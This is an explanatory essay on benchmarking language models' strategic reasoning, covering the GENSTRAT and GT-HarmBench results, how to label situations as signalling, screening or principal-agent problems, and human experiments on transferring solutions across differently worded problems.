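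| **Precision** | How much a player loses by choosing a nearby action instead of the best one |

Temporal contingency mattered most. The researchers calculated it as the share of the variation in a player's payoffs that comes from the better action changing with the circumstances. The rest of the variation comes from some actions being better on average and from luck that affects all actions equally. The table shows two invented examples in which a player can raise or call before the next card appears.

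| | Raise, then high card | Raise, then low card | Call, then high card | Call, then low card | Temporal contingency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Raising is always better by 2** | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **The better action depends on the card** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

A game can score high without requiring planning. If the two cards are equally likely and the player has no clue which is coming, raising and calling in the bottom row are both worth 3 on average, so the player can only guess. Shadarevian and colleagues acknowledge this problem with the example of a bet on a hidden coin. The axis therefore measures a property of the game, and linking that property to an ability requires further evidence.

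### What the tournament found

Twelve models played 40,412 matches. Each pair of models played its deals twice, swapping seats, so that neither benefited from better cards. GPT-6 Astra came first, winning 0.72 chips per game more than the average model, but its lead over the next three was too small to be certain. Llama 3.3 70B, a much older model, came last by a wide margin, at 2.56 chips per game below the average.

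If each model were equally strong in all 50 games, an overall ranking would be enough. Shadarevian and colleagues compared the variance in models' average strengths with the variance from individual models doing better in some games than in others. After removing the effects of chance, they found that the variance between games was 0.34 times the variance in averages. Models' averages therefore account for about 75% of the combined variance (1 ÷ 1.34). Without Llama, the ratio rises to 0.65 and the averages account for about 61%. The ratio without Llama could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14 to 1.31, so it is unclear how much a more detailed profile could add.

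Much of the variation between games also came from changes in the gap between stronger and weaker models, rather than from models having different skills. The researchers subtracted each model's average and put the models on a common scale. A single factor then explained 38% of the remaining variance. In games that scored high on this factor, mostly those with high temporal contingency, the stronger models did even better than usual and the weaker ones even worse, while the ranking stayed much the same. The researchers found no clear evidence of a second factor, though 50 games may be too few to reveal one.

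The results for individual axes are similar. Twelve models and five axes give 60 slopes, each measuring how a model's strength changes as one demand increases. Eleven were statistically significant, and six of those were for temporal contingency. For example, GPT-5.4 gained 0.37 chips per game for each standard deviation of temporal contingency, while Qwen 3.5 lost 0.32. Gemma 4 31B, a mid-ranked model, fits the idea of separate skills better. It gained 0.19 chips for each standard deviation of the information axis, so it did relatively well when a player's own cards mattered more.

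A buyer would also want to know whether a model that does well in one game will do well in similar ones. Shadarevian and colleagues tested this by using the five axes to predict each model's strength in a game from its results in the other 49. They call the error that remains after allowing for chance "local jaggedness". Llama had the highest score, at 0.35, followed by Qwen at 0.17. The leading models from the spring scored between 0.08 and 0.12, but the experiment cannot reliably detect differences smaller than about 0.1. For most models, the axes explained about a third or less of the variation between games, and for Claude Fable 5.1 they explained almost none. Some of the unexplained variation is chance, but games with similar ratings can evidently still suit different models.

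### From card games to a market and a negotiation

The strongest result in *GENSTRAT* concerns six new games that the betting-game generator did not produce. Three are card games and one is a board game with hidden pieces. The fifth is a market in which companies compete over several rounds and can pay to redesign their products. The sixth is a contract negotiation over four issues, in which each side has private values and can offer warranties. Both sides can gain in the market and the negotiation, unlike in the betting games.

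Ten models played all six new games. The correlation between their ranking in the betting games and their ranking in each new game was between 0.66 and 0.88, including 0.78 for the market and 0.82 for the negotiation. For the six new games combined, it was 0.95. LMArena, which ranks models by people's votes on pairs of chatbot answers, had a correlation of only 0.72 with the combined results. After the researchers controlled for a model's LMArena score, the correlation between the betting games and the combined results was still 0.90, although the plausible range ran from 0.34 to 1.

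These correlations are less impressive than they look, because five of the ten models were much stronger than the others. Ranking those five above the rest, with the order within each group chosen at random, would give an average correlation of about 0.76 with any ranking that also put them on top. LMArena puts them on top too, so the advantage of the betting games comes from ordering the models better within each group. LMArena is a limited control, since it measures which answers people prefer. A broad index of performance on difficult tasks would be a harder test.

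If the result holds, it suggests that strategic ability carries over from one kind of game to another. But it weakens the case for giving each pattern its own score, because a buyer who wanted a model to negotiate could learn most of what they needed from card-game scores. Claude Fable 5.1 is a partial exception, since it ranked first in the board game and third in the market but between sixth and eighth in the three card games.

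### How the measuring tool shapes the result

A simulated measure depends on the simulated players. Most of the opponents in *GENSTRAT* came from the better half of 200 randomly generated strategies. In a typical game, the match-up between the two players' strategies explained only 0.06% of the variation in results. This may mean that opponents matter little in these games, or that random strategies are too alike to show how much opponents matter. A game could reward reading a skilled opponent well without this showing up in the simulation.

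The axes can also measure something other than what their names suggest. Rulebooks ranged from about 8,600 to 39,000 characters, and games with a larger state space had longer ones. Llama lost 0.51 chips per game for each standard deviation increase in state space, but only 0.20 after the researchers controlled for rulebook length. So some of its apparent weakness in complex games was probably difficulty with long instructions.

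Changing the axes changed some of the findings. An earlier version of *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and Kotawala, 2026) used six axes and nine models, and found that GPT-5 and Claude were noticeably less consistent across similar games than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The later version cannot separate the leading models by consistency. It reports that models won more when their written reasoning matched a game's demands. For example, planning ahead helped more in games with high temporal contingency. This is some of the best evidence that the new axes reflect real abilities, but the link between matching reasoning and winning was not statistically significant with the earlier axes.

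A model's results also depend on its opponent. GPT-6 Astra worked out the equilibrium strategy for one small game, but its score in that game was one of its worst. The strategy includes some bluffing, and Astra lost six chips every time it bluffed against Llama, because Llama always called.

The choice of games is another limit. In the contractor problem, the hospital and the contractor both gain from the bonus, so a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss cannot represent it. The market and the negotiation don't have this restriction, but the researchers have calculated the five axes only for the 50 betting games. Nobody has yet used simulation to measure the demands of a principal-agent problem or auction design.

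### If one general ability explains most scores

Dividing up a benchmark is useful only if models have different strengths. If a model that is good at one thing is usually good at everything, sub-scores for signalling, finance or planning will mostly repeat the overall score. Several studies have used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying abilities that explain why models' scores on different tasks rise and fall together. According to the ADeLe Team, one 2023 study found a single general factor, another from that year found three, and a 2025 analysis by Epoch AI found two.

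The ADeLe Team argues that such results depend on which models and benchmarks a study includes. If every model in a study can count, counting explains none of the differences between them, even though a model that couldn't count would fail many tasks. This is a good reason not to treat the number of factors as a fact about AI in general, but it is less helpful to someone choosing between today's models, who only needs to know how those models differ. The team also finds it inconsistent to say that models have so few underlying abilities but are "jagged", meaning surprisingly bad at some easy tasks. But one general ability could account for most of the differences in average scores even if models had many odd failures on particular tasks.

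ADeLe's success at prediction is not conclusive either, because its ratings could just be identifying questions that are hard for every model. Its ability profiles are more relevant, because they show that knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while training models to reason step by step improved logic and mind modelling. A large model without this training and a small one with it could therefore have similar overall scores but different strengths.

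Even when models do differ, a sub-score needs enough questions to be worth reporting. Suppose a model gets 80% of a large benchmark right, and its true accuracy on signalling questions is usually within about 5 percentage points of its overall accuracy. A sub-score based on 20 signalling questions has a standard error of about 9 points, so the overall score is a better estimate of the model's accuracy on signalling. The sub-score would need more than 64 questions to be the better estimate. Larger differences take fewer questions to detect, and 20 of each kind would usually be enough to reveal a gap like the 66 points that Raman and colleagues found between stories about consumer goods and stories about technology.

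## Can a real situation be assigned to one pattern?

A signalling sub-score needs a rule for deciding which questions are about signalling. The rule is easy to apply to a question written from Spence's model, but harder to apply to a real situation, such as a hospital looking for a new cleaning contractor. Economists' categories overlap, and the right category may depend on facts that the description leaves out.

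### Where the three patterns overlap

*The Complexity of Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2020) distinguishes the three patterns by who has the information and who acts. The less informed side acts in mechanism design, and the better informed side acts in signalling. In a principal-agent problem with hidden effort, the difficulty is that the agent has no interest of its own in the result.

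One question can still fit two of these definitions. Suppose a seller sets a minimum price for an auction and only one bidder turns up, whose value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. With no rival bid, the bidder either pays the minimum or goes without. The seller's best minimum is 50, which earns 25 on average. This is a mechanism-design problem with one participant. It is also a screening problem, in which a principal (the seller) deals with an agent of unknown type (the bidder). A benchmark builder could reasonably file it under either heading.

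Signalling and screening differ in who moves first. In the textbook chapter *Signalling*, Rasmusen (2005) says that an agent who chooses a signal before the principal offers a contract is signalling, while an agent who chooses it afterwards is being screened. In the earlier course example, workers studied first, and any requirement between 1.6 and 4 years could separate the two types. Suppose instead that competing employers publish their offers first, and one pays 100 to anyone with three years of study. A rival could offer 95 for two years. Productive workers would prefer the rival's offer because it leaves them with 75 instead of 70. Less productive workers would still refuse it because it would leave them with 45 instead of 60. The rival would get workers worth 100 for 95, and this kind of competition pushes the requirement down to 1.6 years.

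When workers move first, as in the signalling game, a three-year requirement can survive because employers may assume that anyone with only two years is unproductive. In *Sorting Out the Differences Between Signaling and Screening Models*, Stiglitz and Weiss (1990) prove more generally that, under certain conditions, every outcome of the screening game is also a possible outcome of the signalling game, which may have others. A news report that graduates earn more would rarely show whether workers or employers moved first, so a question based on it could have one right answer or a range of them.

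Hidden types and hidden effort can also affect the same decision. Suppose careful cleaning costs an efficient contractor 6, as before, and an inefficient one 10. The efficient contractor needs a bonus of 15 to be careful, and the inefficient one needs 25. The hospital cannot tell them apart and has to offer every contractor the same bonus. The table shows what the hospital keeps on average.

| Bonus | From an efficient contractor | From an inefficient contractor | Average if half are efficient |
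|---|---|---|---|
| **15** | 68 | 34 | 51 |
| **25** | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The hospital should offer 25 unless more than about 76% of contractors are efficient. A solver who treated this as a pure hidden-effort problem, with a cost of 6, would answer 15.

The economist Roger Myerson published a general model of such problems in 1982. Gan, Han and colleagues (2022) extend it in *Generalized Principal-Agency*. The agent has a private type and takes a private action. The principal first announces a rule that determines, from the type the agent then reports, what the principal does and which action it recommends. The principal looks for the best rule under which the agent has no reason to lie about its type or ignore the recommendation. Special cases include contract design, Bayesian persuasion and Stackelberg games, in which one player commits to a strategy before the other moves. *Generalized Principal-Agent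 Problem with a Learning Agent* (2024) adds auction design.

These problems differ in difficulty even though they share a model. Gan and colleagues consider a principal that can adapt its rule to the agent's reported type but cannot recommend an action. In persuasion, revealing nothing is optimal for this principal. In contract design and Stackelberg games, computer scientists expect that no fast method can reliably get close to the best rule. These results concern large problems, so they are weak evidence about a test question with two types and two actions. But they suggest that a builder who put all these problems under "generalised principal-agent" would lose useful distinctions.

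### Hiring contains all three

An applicant who takes a difficult course to impress employers is signalling. An employer that designs a selection process, or offers a choice of contracts to see who picks which, is doing mechanism design. Once someone has the job, the employer faces a principal-agent problem.

These parts of hiring can interfere with one another. *Opaque Contracts* (2023) describes the "informed principal" problem, in which the principal knows something that the agent does not, and the agent treats the contract offer as a signal. Suppose an employer can pay a salesperson either a salary of 50 or a 10% commission. If the product is good, sales will be 1,000 and the commission will cost 100; if it is poor, sales will be 400 and the commission will cost 40. The employer would therefore prefer to pay a commission only if the product is poor. An applicant who works this out should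 be suspicious of a commission, even though commission is a standard remedy for hidden effort.

Economists and computer scientists have modelled some of these mixtures. *Hiring for An Uncertain Task* (2024) combines contract design with information design. In *Auctions with Contract Design* (2026), agents compete for a job, and the principal selects a winner and then has to encourage it to put in effort. A hospital that asked several contractors to bid and paid the winner by results would be in much the same position.

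### How the players' values change the game

Even a two-by-two game can have more than one label, because its pattern depends on what the players value. In the first section's Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each player values one of the other's points as much as w of their own. The table shows what each outcome is worth to a player.

| w | Both cooperate | Only the other cooperates | Both defect | Only this player cooperates | Game |
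|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| **0.5** | 4.5 | 5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | Chicken |
| **1** | 6 | 5 | 2 | 5 | Harmony |

The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when w is below 0.25, Chicken when w is between 0.25 and 2/3, and Harmony, where cooperating is always better, when w is above 2/3. In Chicken, a player does better by defecting if the other cooperates and by cooperating if the other defects, so one player can cooperate while the other defects in equilibrium.

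The sizes of the payoffs matter too. If they are 5, 4, 3 and 0, the game is again a Prisoner's Dilemma when w is 0. When w is 0.5, mutual cooperation is worth 6, defecting on a cooperator 5, mutual defection 4.5 and cooperating alone 2.5. The game is then a Stag Hunt, in which each player wants to cooperate if the other does. The same degree of concern for the other player turns one Prisoner's Dilemma into Chicken and another into a Stag Hunt.

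In theory, payoffs should already include everything a player values, so w should be zero by definition. But a benchmark builder can choose only the points or dollars in the question. The label "Prisoner's Dilemma" describes those payoffs, and the model may be playing a different game. When researchers measured preferences directly, three models in the first section gave a partner's payoff about the same weight as their own. For a player with such preferences, the textbook Prisoner's Dilemma is Harmony. If only one player has them, the game is no longer symmetric, and none of these names fits.

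### Sorting AI risks into six games

*GT-HarmBench* is the largest attempt to match realistic situations to games. Its builders started with 1,612 entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of ways AI could cause harm. They asked GPT-5.1 which entries involved strategic interaction between several actors, and which of six symmetric two-player games could represent each one. GPT-5.1 classified 604 entries as strategic and matched them to an average of 3.01 games each.

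This average depends partly on the prompt, which told GPT-5.1 to "be generous about game fit". A stricter prompt would probably have produced fewer matches. But GPT-5.1 could choose only from symmetric games in which both players know all the payoffs and move at the same time. A longer list that also covered hidden effort and signalling might have produced more matches.

GPT-5.1 matched 501 of the 604 risks to the Prisoner's Dilemma and 485 to the Stag Hunt, so at least 382 risks (63%) matched both. The two games require different reasoning, because only the Stag Hunt can give a self-interested player a reason to cooperate.

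GPT-5.1 then wrote a scenario for each of the 1,816 pairs of a risk and a game, and scored each one on realism and how well it fitted the intended game. The builders kept the 1,535 that scored at least 8 out of 10 on both. Nearly all the Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios passed, but only 65% of the Stag Hunt ones did, which may mean some of those risks were a poor match for the game. A program also confirmed that 99.7% of the final scenarios had payoffs in the right order for their game.

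Two members of the research team read 30 of the scenarios without the payoffs, decided which game each one represented, and agreed on 26. Their kappa was 0.84, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some models could also identify the games, with Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.1 each naming the intended one about 97% of the time.

This agreement shows that the scenarios are clear, but not that each original risk has only one pattern. In one scenario, a defence minister must choose whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons or accelerate their development. The minister describes accelerating while the rival accepts limits as "my best outcome" and accepting limits alone as "by far my worst case". The minister ranks the other two outcomes just as plainly, so a reader who knows the six games can identify the right one from the ranking alone.

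If other countries would punish anyone who exceeded the limits, so that mutual limits became the minister's best outcome, the scenario would be a Stag Hunt. Two readers could agree on the pattern of each version and still not know which version matches the actual arms race, because that depends on how severe the punishment would be. To test whether real situations have one pattern, the researchers would have needed people to label the original catalogue entries independently, but only GPT-5.1 labelled them.

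### What the labels reveal about models

The builders tested 15 models, each playing both sides. The table shows how often the two choices produced the highest total payoff.

| Game | What each player faces | Scenarios | Highest total reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | Defecting is always better, but mutual defection is worse than mutual cooperation | 490 | 47% |
| **Chicken** | Aggression pays if the other gives way and is disastrous if neither does | 379 | 77% |
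| **Stag Hunt** | Cooperating is best if the other cooperates, and otherwise the safe option is | 317 | 57% |
| **Coordination** | Any matching choice is equally good | 180 | 80% |
| **Battle of the Sexes** | Both want to match, but each prefers a different option | 141 | 47% |
| **No Conflict** | The same option is best for both | 28 | Nearly 100% |

Models reached the highest total in 61% of all scenarios, but the rate varied widely by model and game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios, Claude 4.5 Opus reached it 98% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 18% and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%. In the Stag Hunt, Gemini 3 Flash reached it 85% of the time and tied for first place.

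Supporters of organising by structure can point out that an overall score would miss the difference in Gemini 3 Flash's results between patterns. But those results also depend heavily on how each risk is labelled. At least 203 risks appear in the benchmark both as a Prisoner's Dilemma and as a Stag Hunt. An evaluator would think Gemini 3 Flash a dangerous adviser if given only the Prisoner's Dilemma versions of these risks, and a good one if given only the Stag Hunt versions.

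The label does not always determine the right answer. In Chicken, the highest total may come from both players giving way or from only one, depending on the exact payoffs. When the researchers replaced the payoffs GPT-5.1 had made up with random ones that kept the same order from highest to lowest, the outcome with the highest total changed in 67% of draws, mostly because the original totals had been tied. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so their Chicken scores are better for comparing models than for judging how safe any one of them is.

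### The same payoffs with and without a story

The scenarios normally describe the outcomes in words. When the researchers added the numerical payoffs, models played the equilibrium more often in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, by 7.7 percentage points. They chose the outcome with the highest total payoff less often, by 10.6 points. Most of the change came from the GPT-5 models, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open-weight models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o hardly changed, and Grok 4.1 Fast moved in the opposite direction.

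Removing the story had a much larger effect. When models saw only a payoff table with options called A and B, equilibrium play in the Prisoner's Dilemma rose by 62 percentage points, to 91%. Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated on both sides in 98% of the scenarios with the story and in none without it.

One explanation is that the story and the table are different games to a model that cares about people other than the players. In another scenario, two psychiatrists are recruiting patients for a drug trial, and each has to decide whether to explain the risks fully or rush patients into signing. Only the psychiatrists have payoffs. A model that gives enough weight to the patients will want to explain the risks whatever the other psychiatrist does, so it faces no dilemma. The bare table has no patients, so the same model may defect.

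This cannot be the whole explanation, because cooperation also fell when the researchers added the numbers to the story and kept the patients in it. Numerical payoffs may prompt some models to give the textbook answer, or to assume that their task is to maximise their own score. The evidence does not show how much of the larger shift comes from each cause. Whatever the mix of causes, a score on bare Prisoner's Dilemma tables is a poor guide to what a model will recommend in a story with the same payoffs.

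A sentence about the other player can also change which game is being played. In one set of tests on six models, the researchers told each side in Chicken that the other had promised, or signed a contract, to give way. The best response to someone who will give way is to be aggressive, and both sides had this information, so mutual aggression rose from 6% of cases to 26% with promises and 38% with contracts. Each side was now responding to a known move, which is a simpler problem than Chicken, but the benchmark still classifies these scenarios as Chicken.

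### Translating descriptions into formal games

A builder could try to avoid these judgements by having a program turn each description into a formal game. Mensfelt, Stathis and Trencsenyi (2024), in *Autoformalization of Game Descriptions using Large Language Models*, made an early attempt with GPT-4o, now an old model. They gave it one worked example, the Prisoner's Dilemma, and asked it to translate each of 110 other descriptions into a logic program that could list the possible moves and payoffs. Ten descriptions used the standard stories for five well-known games. GPT-4o had written the other 100 as new stories for the same games, half of them without numerical payoffs.

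The translations had the right meaning for all the standard stories, 90% of the new stories with numbers and 83% of the new stories without them. Most of the errors were misplaced payoffs. A current model would probably make fewer errors.

Mensfelt and colleagues left five of the 100 new stories out of these percentages because they found them incomplete or ambiguous, so there was no correct translation to compare with. A more accurate translator would not solve this problem. A model wrote each story to fit a particular game, so the share of incomplete or ambiguous descriptions would probably be higher among incident reports or emails.

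Deng, Wang and Savani (2025), in *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations*, translate descriptions into game trees, which record the order of moves as well as the payoffs. Their system checks and corrects its own code, and standard software can then calculate the equilibria. They report that it produces accurate games much more often than simpler methods do. Unlike a payoff table, a tree can show that a worker studies before an employer makes an offer, so this approach suits signalling and contract problems better. But if the description omits who moved first, the order in the tree will be a guess, and the tree will look as definite as one based on a full description.

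### Several labels, or one label for each decision

Builders could let each item have several labels, but this makes sense only when the situation contains more than one pattern. Hiring, for example, involves both signalling and hidden effort, so both labels are correct. The minister's choice cannot be both a Prisoner's Dilemma and a Stag Hunt, because the two games differ on whether accelerating alone is better for the minister than mutual limits. If both labels seem possible, the description lacks a fact, and the builder should supply it.

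Giving a question several labels also makes sub-scores harder to tell apart. Suppose *GT-HarmBench* had turned each of the 604 risks into one question and given it every label that GPT-5.1 suggested. At least 76% of the Prisoner's Dilemma questions would also have counted towards the Stag Hunt sub-score. Even if a model got every Prisoner's Dilemma question outside this overlap right and every Stag Hunt question outside it wrong, its two sub-scores would differ by no more than about 24 points. *GT-HarmBench* avoided this by using a separate scenario for each game.

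In hiring, labelling each decision works better than labelling the whole situation. How much weight to give a qualification is a signalling question, which selection process to use is a mechanism-design question, and how large a bonus to pay is a principal-agent question. The builder can calculate an answer to each if the question specifies the order of moves, what each side knows and what each side values, such as two firms caring only about their own profits.

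Some decisions will still involve two patterns. Setting a bonus for a contractor who might be efficient or inefficient, for example, involves both hidden effort and hidden type. A pair of questions can separate them. In the first, the hospital knows that careful cleaning costs the contractor 6, and the correct bonus is 15. In the second, half of all contractors have a cost of 10 and the hospital cannot tell which, so the correct bonus is 25. A model that gets only the first right can handle hidden effort alone but not hidden effort combined with hidden type.

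Splitting a situation into decisions does some of the model's work for it. In KWBench, noticing the incentive problem was part of the test. A builder can keep that part by giving the model all the documents and leaving the labels out of the question. The labels then depend on the builder's reading of the documents, so several people should label each decision independently before anyone writes an answer key. If they disagree because a fact is missing, the builder can add it. If they still disagree, the item could stay in a benchmark of professional work, where graders judge the finished product, but it should not count towards the sub-score for any one pattern.

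## Does one pattern demand one ability? Evidence from people

A solver may get one question right and another wrong even if everyone agrees that the two have the same pattern. Someone who has managed cleaners, for example, might see at once why a flat fee would fail in a hospital but miss the same problem with a software agent that checks invoices. Organising tasks by pattern is useful only if success on one version of a pattern predicts success on others. Psychologists and economists have tested this on people for decades by giving them problems that differ in wording but not in structure.

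### Four steps from a story to a decision

Solving a strategic problem that comes with a story takes four steps. In the cleaning example, the hospital must first recognise that it cannot see its contractor's effort and that pay could influence that effort. It must then represent the problem by expressing what the contractor gains from careful and careless work in terms of the bonus. Next, it must solve for the smallest bonus that makes careful work worthwhile for the contractor, which is 15. Finally, it must act on the answer, even if some managers dislike paying a bonus for ordinary cleaning.

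The user with the invoice agent has to do the same calculation, but the other steps may differ. For example, to recognise the problem, the user has to know that the agent's owner could switch to a cheaper model without telling anyone.

Suppose a solver attempts the same 100 problems in three formats. The scores below are invented.

| What the solver receives | Score | Steps it has to take |
|---|---|---|
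| **The bare game: players, moves and payoffs** | 95% | Solve |
| **A story and the name of the pattern** | 90% | Represent, solve |
| **The story alone** | 60% | Recognise, represent, solve |

This solver loses five points when it has to extract the game from a story, and another 30 when it also has to notice what kind of game it is. More practice on bare games would hardly help it, but a solver that scored 62%, 61% and 60% would need that practice. A benchmark that used only stories would give both solvers the same score.

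The 30-point drop is an imperfect measure of recognition, because the name of a pattern also suggests which quantities to look for. None of the three formats tests whether a solver acts on its answer. An evaluator could test this by asking about the payoffs and, separately, letting the solver choose, as Malenfant did with Fable 5.

### One puzzle in several stories

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and, in its simplest form, three disks of different sizes. The solver must reach a particular arrangement by moving one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Each disk can be on any of the three pegs, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 arrangements.

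Psychologists rewrote this puzzle as a story about three monsters holding globes. In one version, the monsters pass the globes to one another. In another, they change the sizes of their globes, so each monster corresponds to a disk and the size of its globe corresponds to a peg. Both versions have 27 arrangements with the same moves between them, and a program that could solve one could solve the other. People took about twice as long on the version with changing sizes. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon (1985), in *Why Are Some Problems Hard?*, tested a wider range of versions. The hardest took people up to 16 times as long as the easiest, which was the original with disks and pegs.

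Recognition cannot explain much of this difference, because each version states its own rules and a person can solve it without having heard of the Tower of Hanoi. Representation is a better explanation, since it is harder to keep track of imaginary globe sizes than to look at disks on pegs. *Thinking With a Mouse* supports this. People who could manipulate the puzzle directly on a screen solved the version with changing sizes in half the time of those using pencil and paper.

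A story can also make a problem easier. Cooper and Kagel (2001), in *The Impact of Meaningful Context on Strategic Play in Signaling Games*, describe a famous example from the psychology of logic. Four cards each have an A or a K on one side and a 4 or a 7 on the other. The visible sides are A, K, 4 and 7, and people must pick the two cards that test the rule "every A has a 4 on the back". The answer is A and 7, because only an A with a 7 on the other side breaks the rule. Only about 10% of people get this right. In another version, each card has a drink on one side and an age on the other, and the rule is that a 16-year-old must be drinking soda. About 70% correctly choose the cards for beer and 16.

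Some people may have solved the drinking-age version without any abstract reasoning, because they already knew how to catch an underage drinker. If so, the two versions differ even in the solving step, since one requires logic and the other requires remembering how such rules work.

### Noticing that an old solution applies

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) tested recognition more directly by asking students how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Strong rays would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weak rays would leave the tumour unharmed. One answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so they are strong only where they meet. Only 8% of students thought of this without help.

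In one experiment, Gick and Holyoak had students memorise three stories. In one story, a general wants to capture a fortress, but a large force would set off the mines on the roads to it. He splits his army into small groups that arrive by different roads at the same time. The students then tried to solve the tumour problem, and some were told that one of the stories might help. With the hint, 11 of 12 students solved the problem. Without the hint, 3 of 15 did, and probably only one of those three had noticed the connection to the general's story.

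Both groups remembered the general's story equally well, and the hint did not specify which story was relevant or how to use it. Most students without the hint therefore seem to have had what they needed to solve the problem, but did not realise it. The groups were small, but Bauernschmidt repeated the comparison in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and found that students without a hint did no better than students who had never read the story.

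The gap was smaller when students memorised only the general's story. In that experiment, 43% of students solved the problem before receiving a hint, and 76% had solved it by the end. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) cite several earlier studies in which people were much less likely to make such connections unprompted when the two problems came from different domains and looked unlike each other. Those studies give reason to doubt that a skill learned in finance will appear in medicine.

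Some difficulty remained even with a hint. In another experiment, Gick and Holyoak told all the students who read a story to try to use it. Of those who read about the attack on the fortress, 76% gave at least part of the answer, compared with 49% of those who read about a general who divides his troops in the same way for a parade. Both stories contained the same solution, but the parade matched the doctor's problem less closely, so students had to do more work to map the story onto the problem.

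People can also see a likeness between two problems and carry over a solution that suits only the first. Some students had to invent their own ways to capture the fortress, and 24 of them suggested sending small groups down one road, one after another. Of these, 42% went on to suggest spreading the rays out over time, compared with 14% of the others. That would not work, because the tumour and the healthy tissue would still receive the same dose.

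Novick and Holyoak (1991) explain that when people score higher with a hint than without one, this is evidence that they have trouble retrieving the earlier problem from memory. KWBench still lacks a comparison of scores with and without a hint.

### Labels in a signalling game

The tumour problem has only one decision-maker, so it is not strategic. Cooper and Kagel studied a signalling game, in which an existing firm has either high or low costs and chooses an output from 1 to 7. Another firm sees the output but not the costs, and decides whether to enter the market. Entering is profitable only if the existing firm has high costs.

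If existing firms ignored the effect on entry, those with high costs would choose an output of 2 and those with low costs would choose 4. A high-cost firm can disguise itself as a low-cost one by producing more than it otherwise would, which Cooper and Kagel call strategic play. Some participants read about "existing firms" with high or low costs, while others read about "A players" of type A1 or A2 who chose numbers.

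In the first 12 rounds, high-cost firms played strategically 47% of the time with the meaningful labels and 29% with the generic ones. The gap faded as people gained experience. The sessions with meaningful labels also displayed past results in colour and in order, but adding this display to sessions with generic labels did not reliably increase strategic play. The rules and payoffs were the same with both sets of labels, so the words probably helped people picture what the other firm would be thinking. A bare game is therefore not always the easiest version for people, although it was for the invented solver.

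Cooper and Kagel (2007), in *The Role of Context and Team Play in Cross-Game Learning*, tested whether experience in one signalling game helped people in another. Participants first learned the game in which high-cost firms hide among low-cost ones. The researchers then changed the other firm's payoffs. The table shows that firm's expected payoff when it cannot tell which type it faces.

| | Enter | Stay out |
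|---|---|---|
| **Before the change** | 187 | 250 |
| **After the change** | 350 | 250 |

After the change, high-cost firms can no longer deter entry by blending in with low-cost firms. A low-cost firm now has to prove its type by choosing an output of 6, which would never be worthwhile for a high-cost firm. The reasoning is much the same as before, since the firm still has to work out what its output will lead the other firm to believe, but the right behaviour is different.

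In the first rounds after the change, low-cost firms with meaningful labels played strategically 35% of the time, almost three times as often as beginners. Those with generic labels did so only 7% of the time, less often than beginners. People with generic labels may have learned only that 4 was a good number, while people with meaningful labels learned why it was good.

The size of the early benefit is uncertain. When Cooper and Kagel adjusted for how often the other firms entered, the estimated advantage over beginners halved and was no longer statistically significant in the first rounds, though it was significant in later ones. The harm from experience with generic labels remained after the adjustment.

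In another experiment, the researchers changed the appearance of the game but not its structure. They rescaled the payoffs and reversed the order of the table. For some participants, they also changed the wording, so that firms chose prices instead of quantities. Participants who kept the generic wording continued to improve. Those whose wording changed from quantities to prices stalled, with low-cost firms playing strategically 38.5% of the time before the change and 39.1% after it. This group had almost caught up by the next set of rounds.

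This stall was modest, and it is not statistically reliable after allowing for the fact that people in the same session may have influenced one another. But an earlier experiment by the same researchers found a similar stall. Pairs of people who made decisions together did not stall. They played strategically 94% of the time before the switch to prices and 99% after it, and their messages suggest that almost all of them saw that the game was essentially the same. How much a new cover story sets a solver back may therefore depend on how well the solver understood the old one.

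### Whether depth of reasoning carries over

If the solving step is a single ability, people who reason further ahead than others in one bare game should also do so in another. *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication* (Georganas, Healy and Weber, 2014) tested this with 116 students and ten games from two families.

They used a theory that sorts players into levels to measure how far ahead people reason. A Level-0 player chooses at random. A Level-1 player chooses the best response to a Level-0 player, a Level-2 player chooses the best response to a Level-1 player, and so on.

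In one of the four undercutting games, two players each pick a number from 1 to 7. A player wins $10 from the other by picking 4 if the other's number is above 4, or by picking exactly one less than the other's number if it is 4 or lower. Against a random opponent, the best choice is 4. A Level-2 player expects the other to pick 4 and so picks 3, and a Level-3 player picks 2. In equilibrium, both players pick 1.

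In the six guessing games, each player has a range and a target. In one, a player can guess from 100 to 500 and wants to be as close as possible to 0.7 times the opponent's guess. The opponent can guess from 300 to 900 and aims for 1.3 times the player's guess. A Level-1 player assumes that the opponent will guess 600 on average, and so guesses 0.7 × 600 = 420. A Level-2 player expects a Level-1 opponent, who assumes that the player will guess 300 on average and so guesses 1.3 × 300 = 390. The Level-2 player's best response is 0.7 × 390 = 273.

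The table shows how often a person had the same level in two games, or in the two families.

| Comparison | Same level | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| **Undercutting games with guessing games** | 27.3% | 29.4% |
| **One undercutting game with another** | 57.6% | 26.3% |
| **One guessing game with another** | 34.7% | 31.1% |

A person's level in one family did not predict their level in the other. It also did not predict which of two people would reason further in the other family. Among pairs of people whose levels differed in both families, the person with the higher level in one had the lower level in the other slightly more than half the time. Short tests of intelligence and memory also mostly failed to predict people's levels.

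The undercutting games support organising tasks by structure, because people behaved fairly consistently across similar games. The guessing games are evidence against it, because they share one rule and differ only in their ranges and targets, yet knowing a person's level in one game barely helped predict their level in another.

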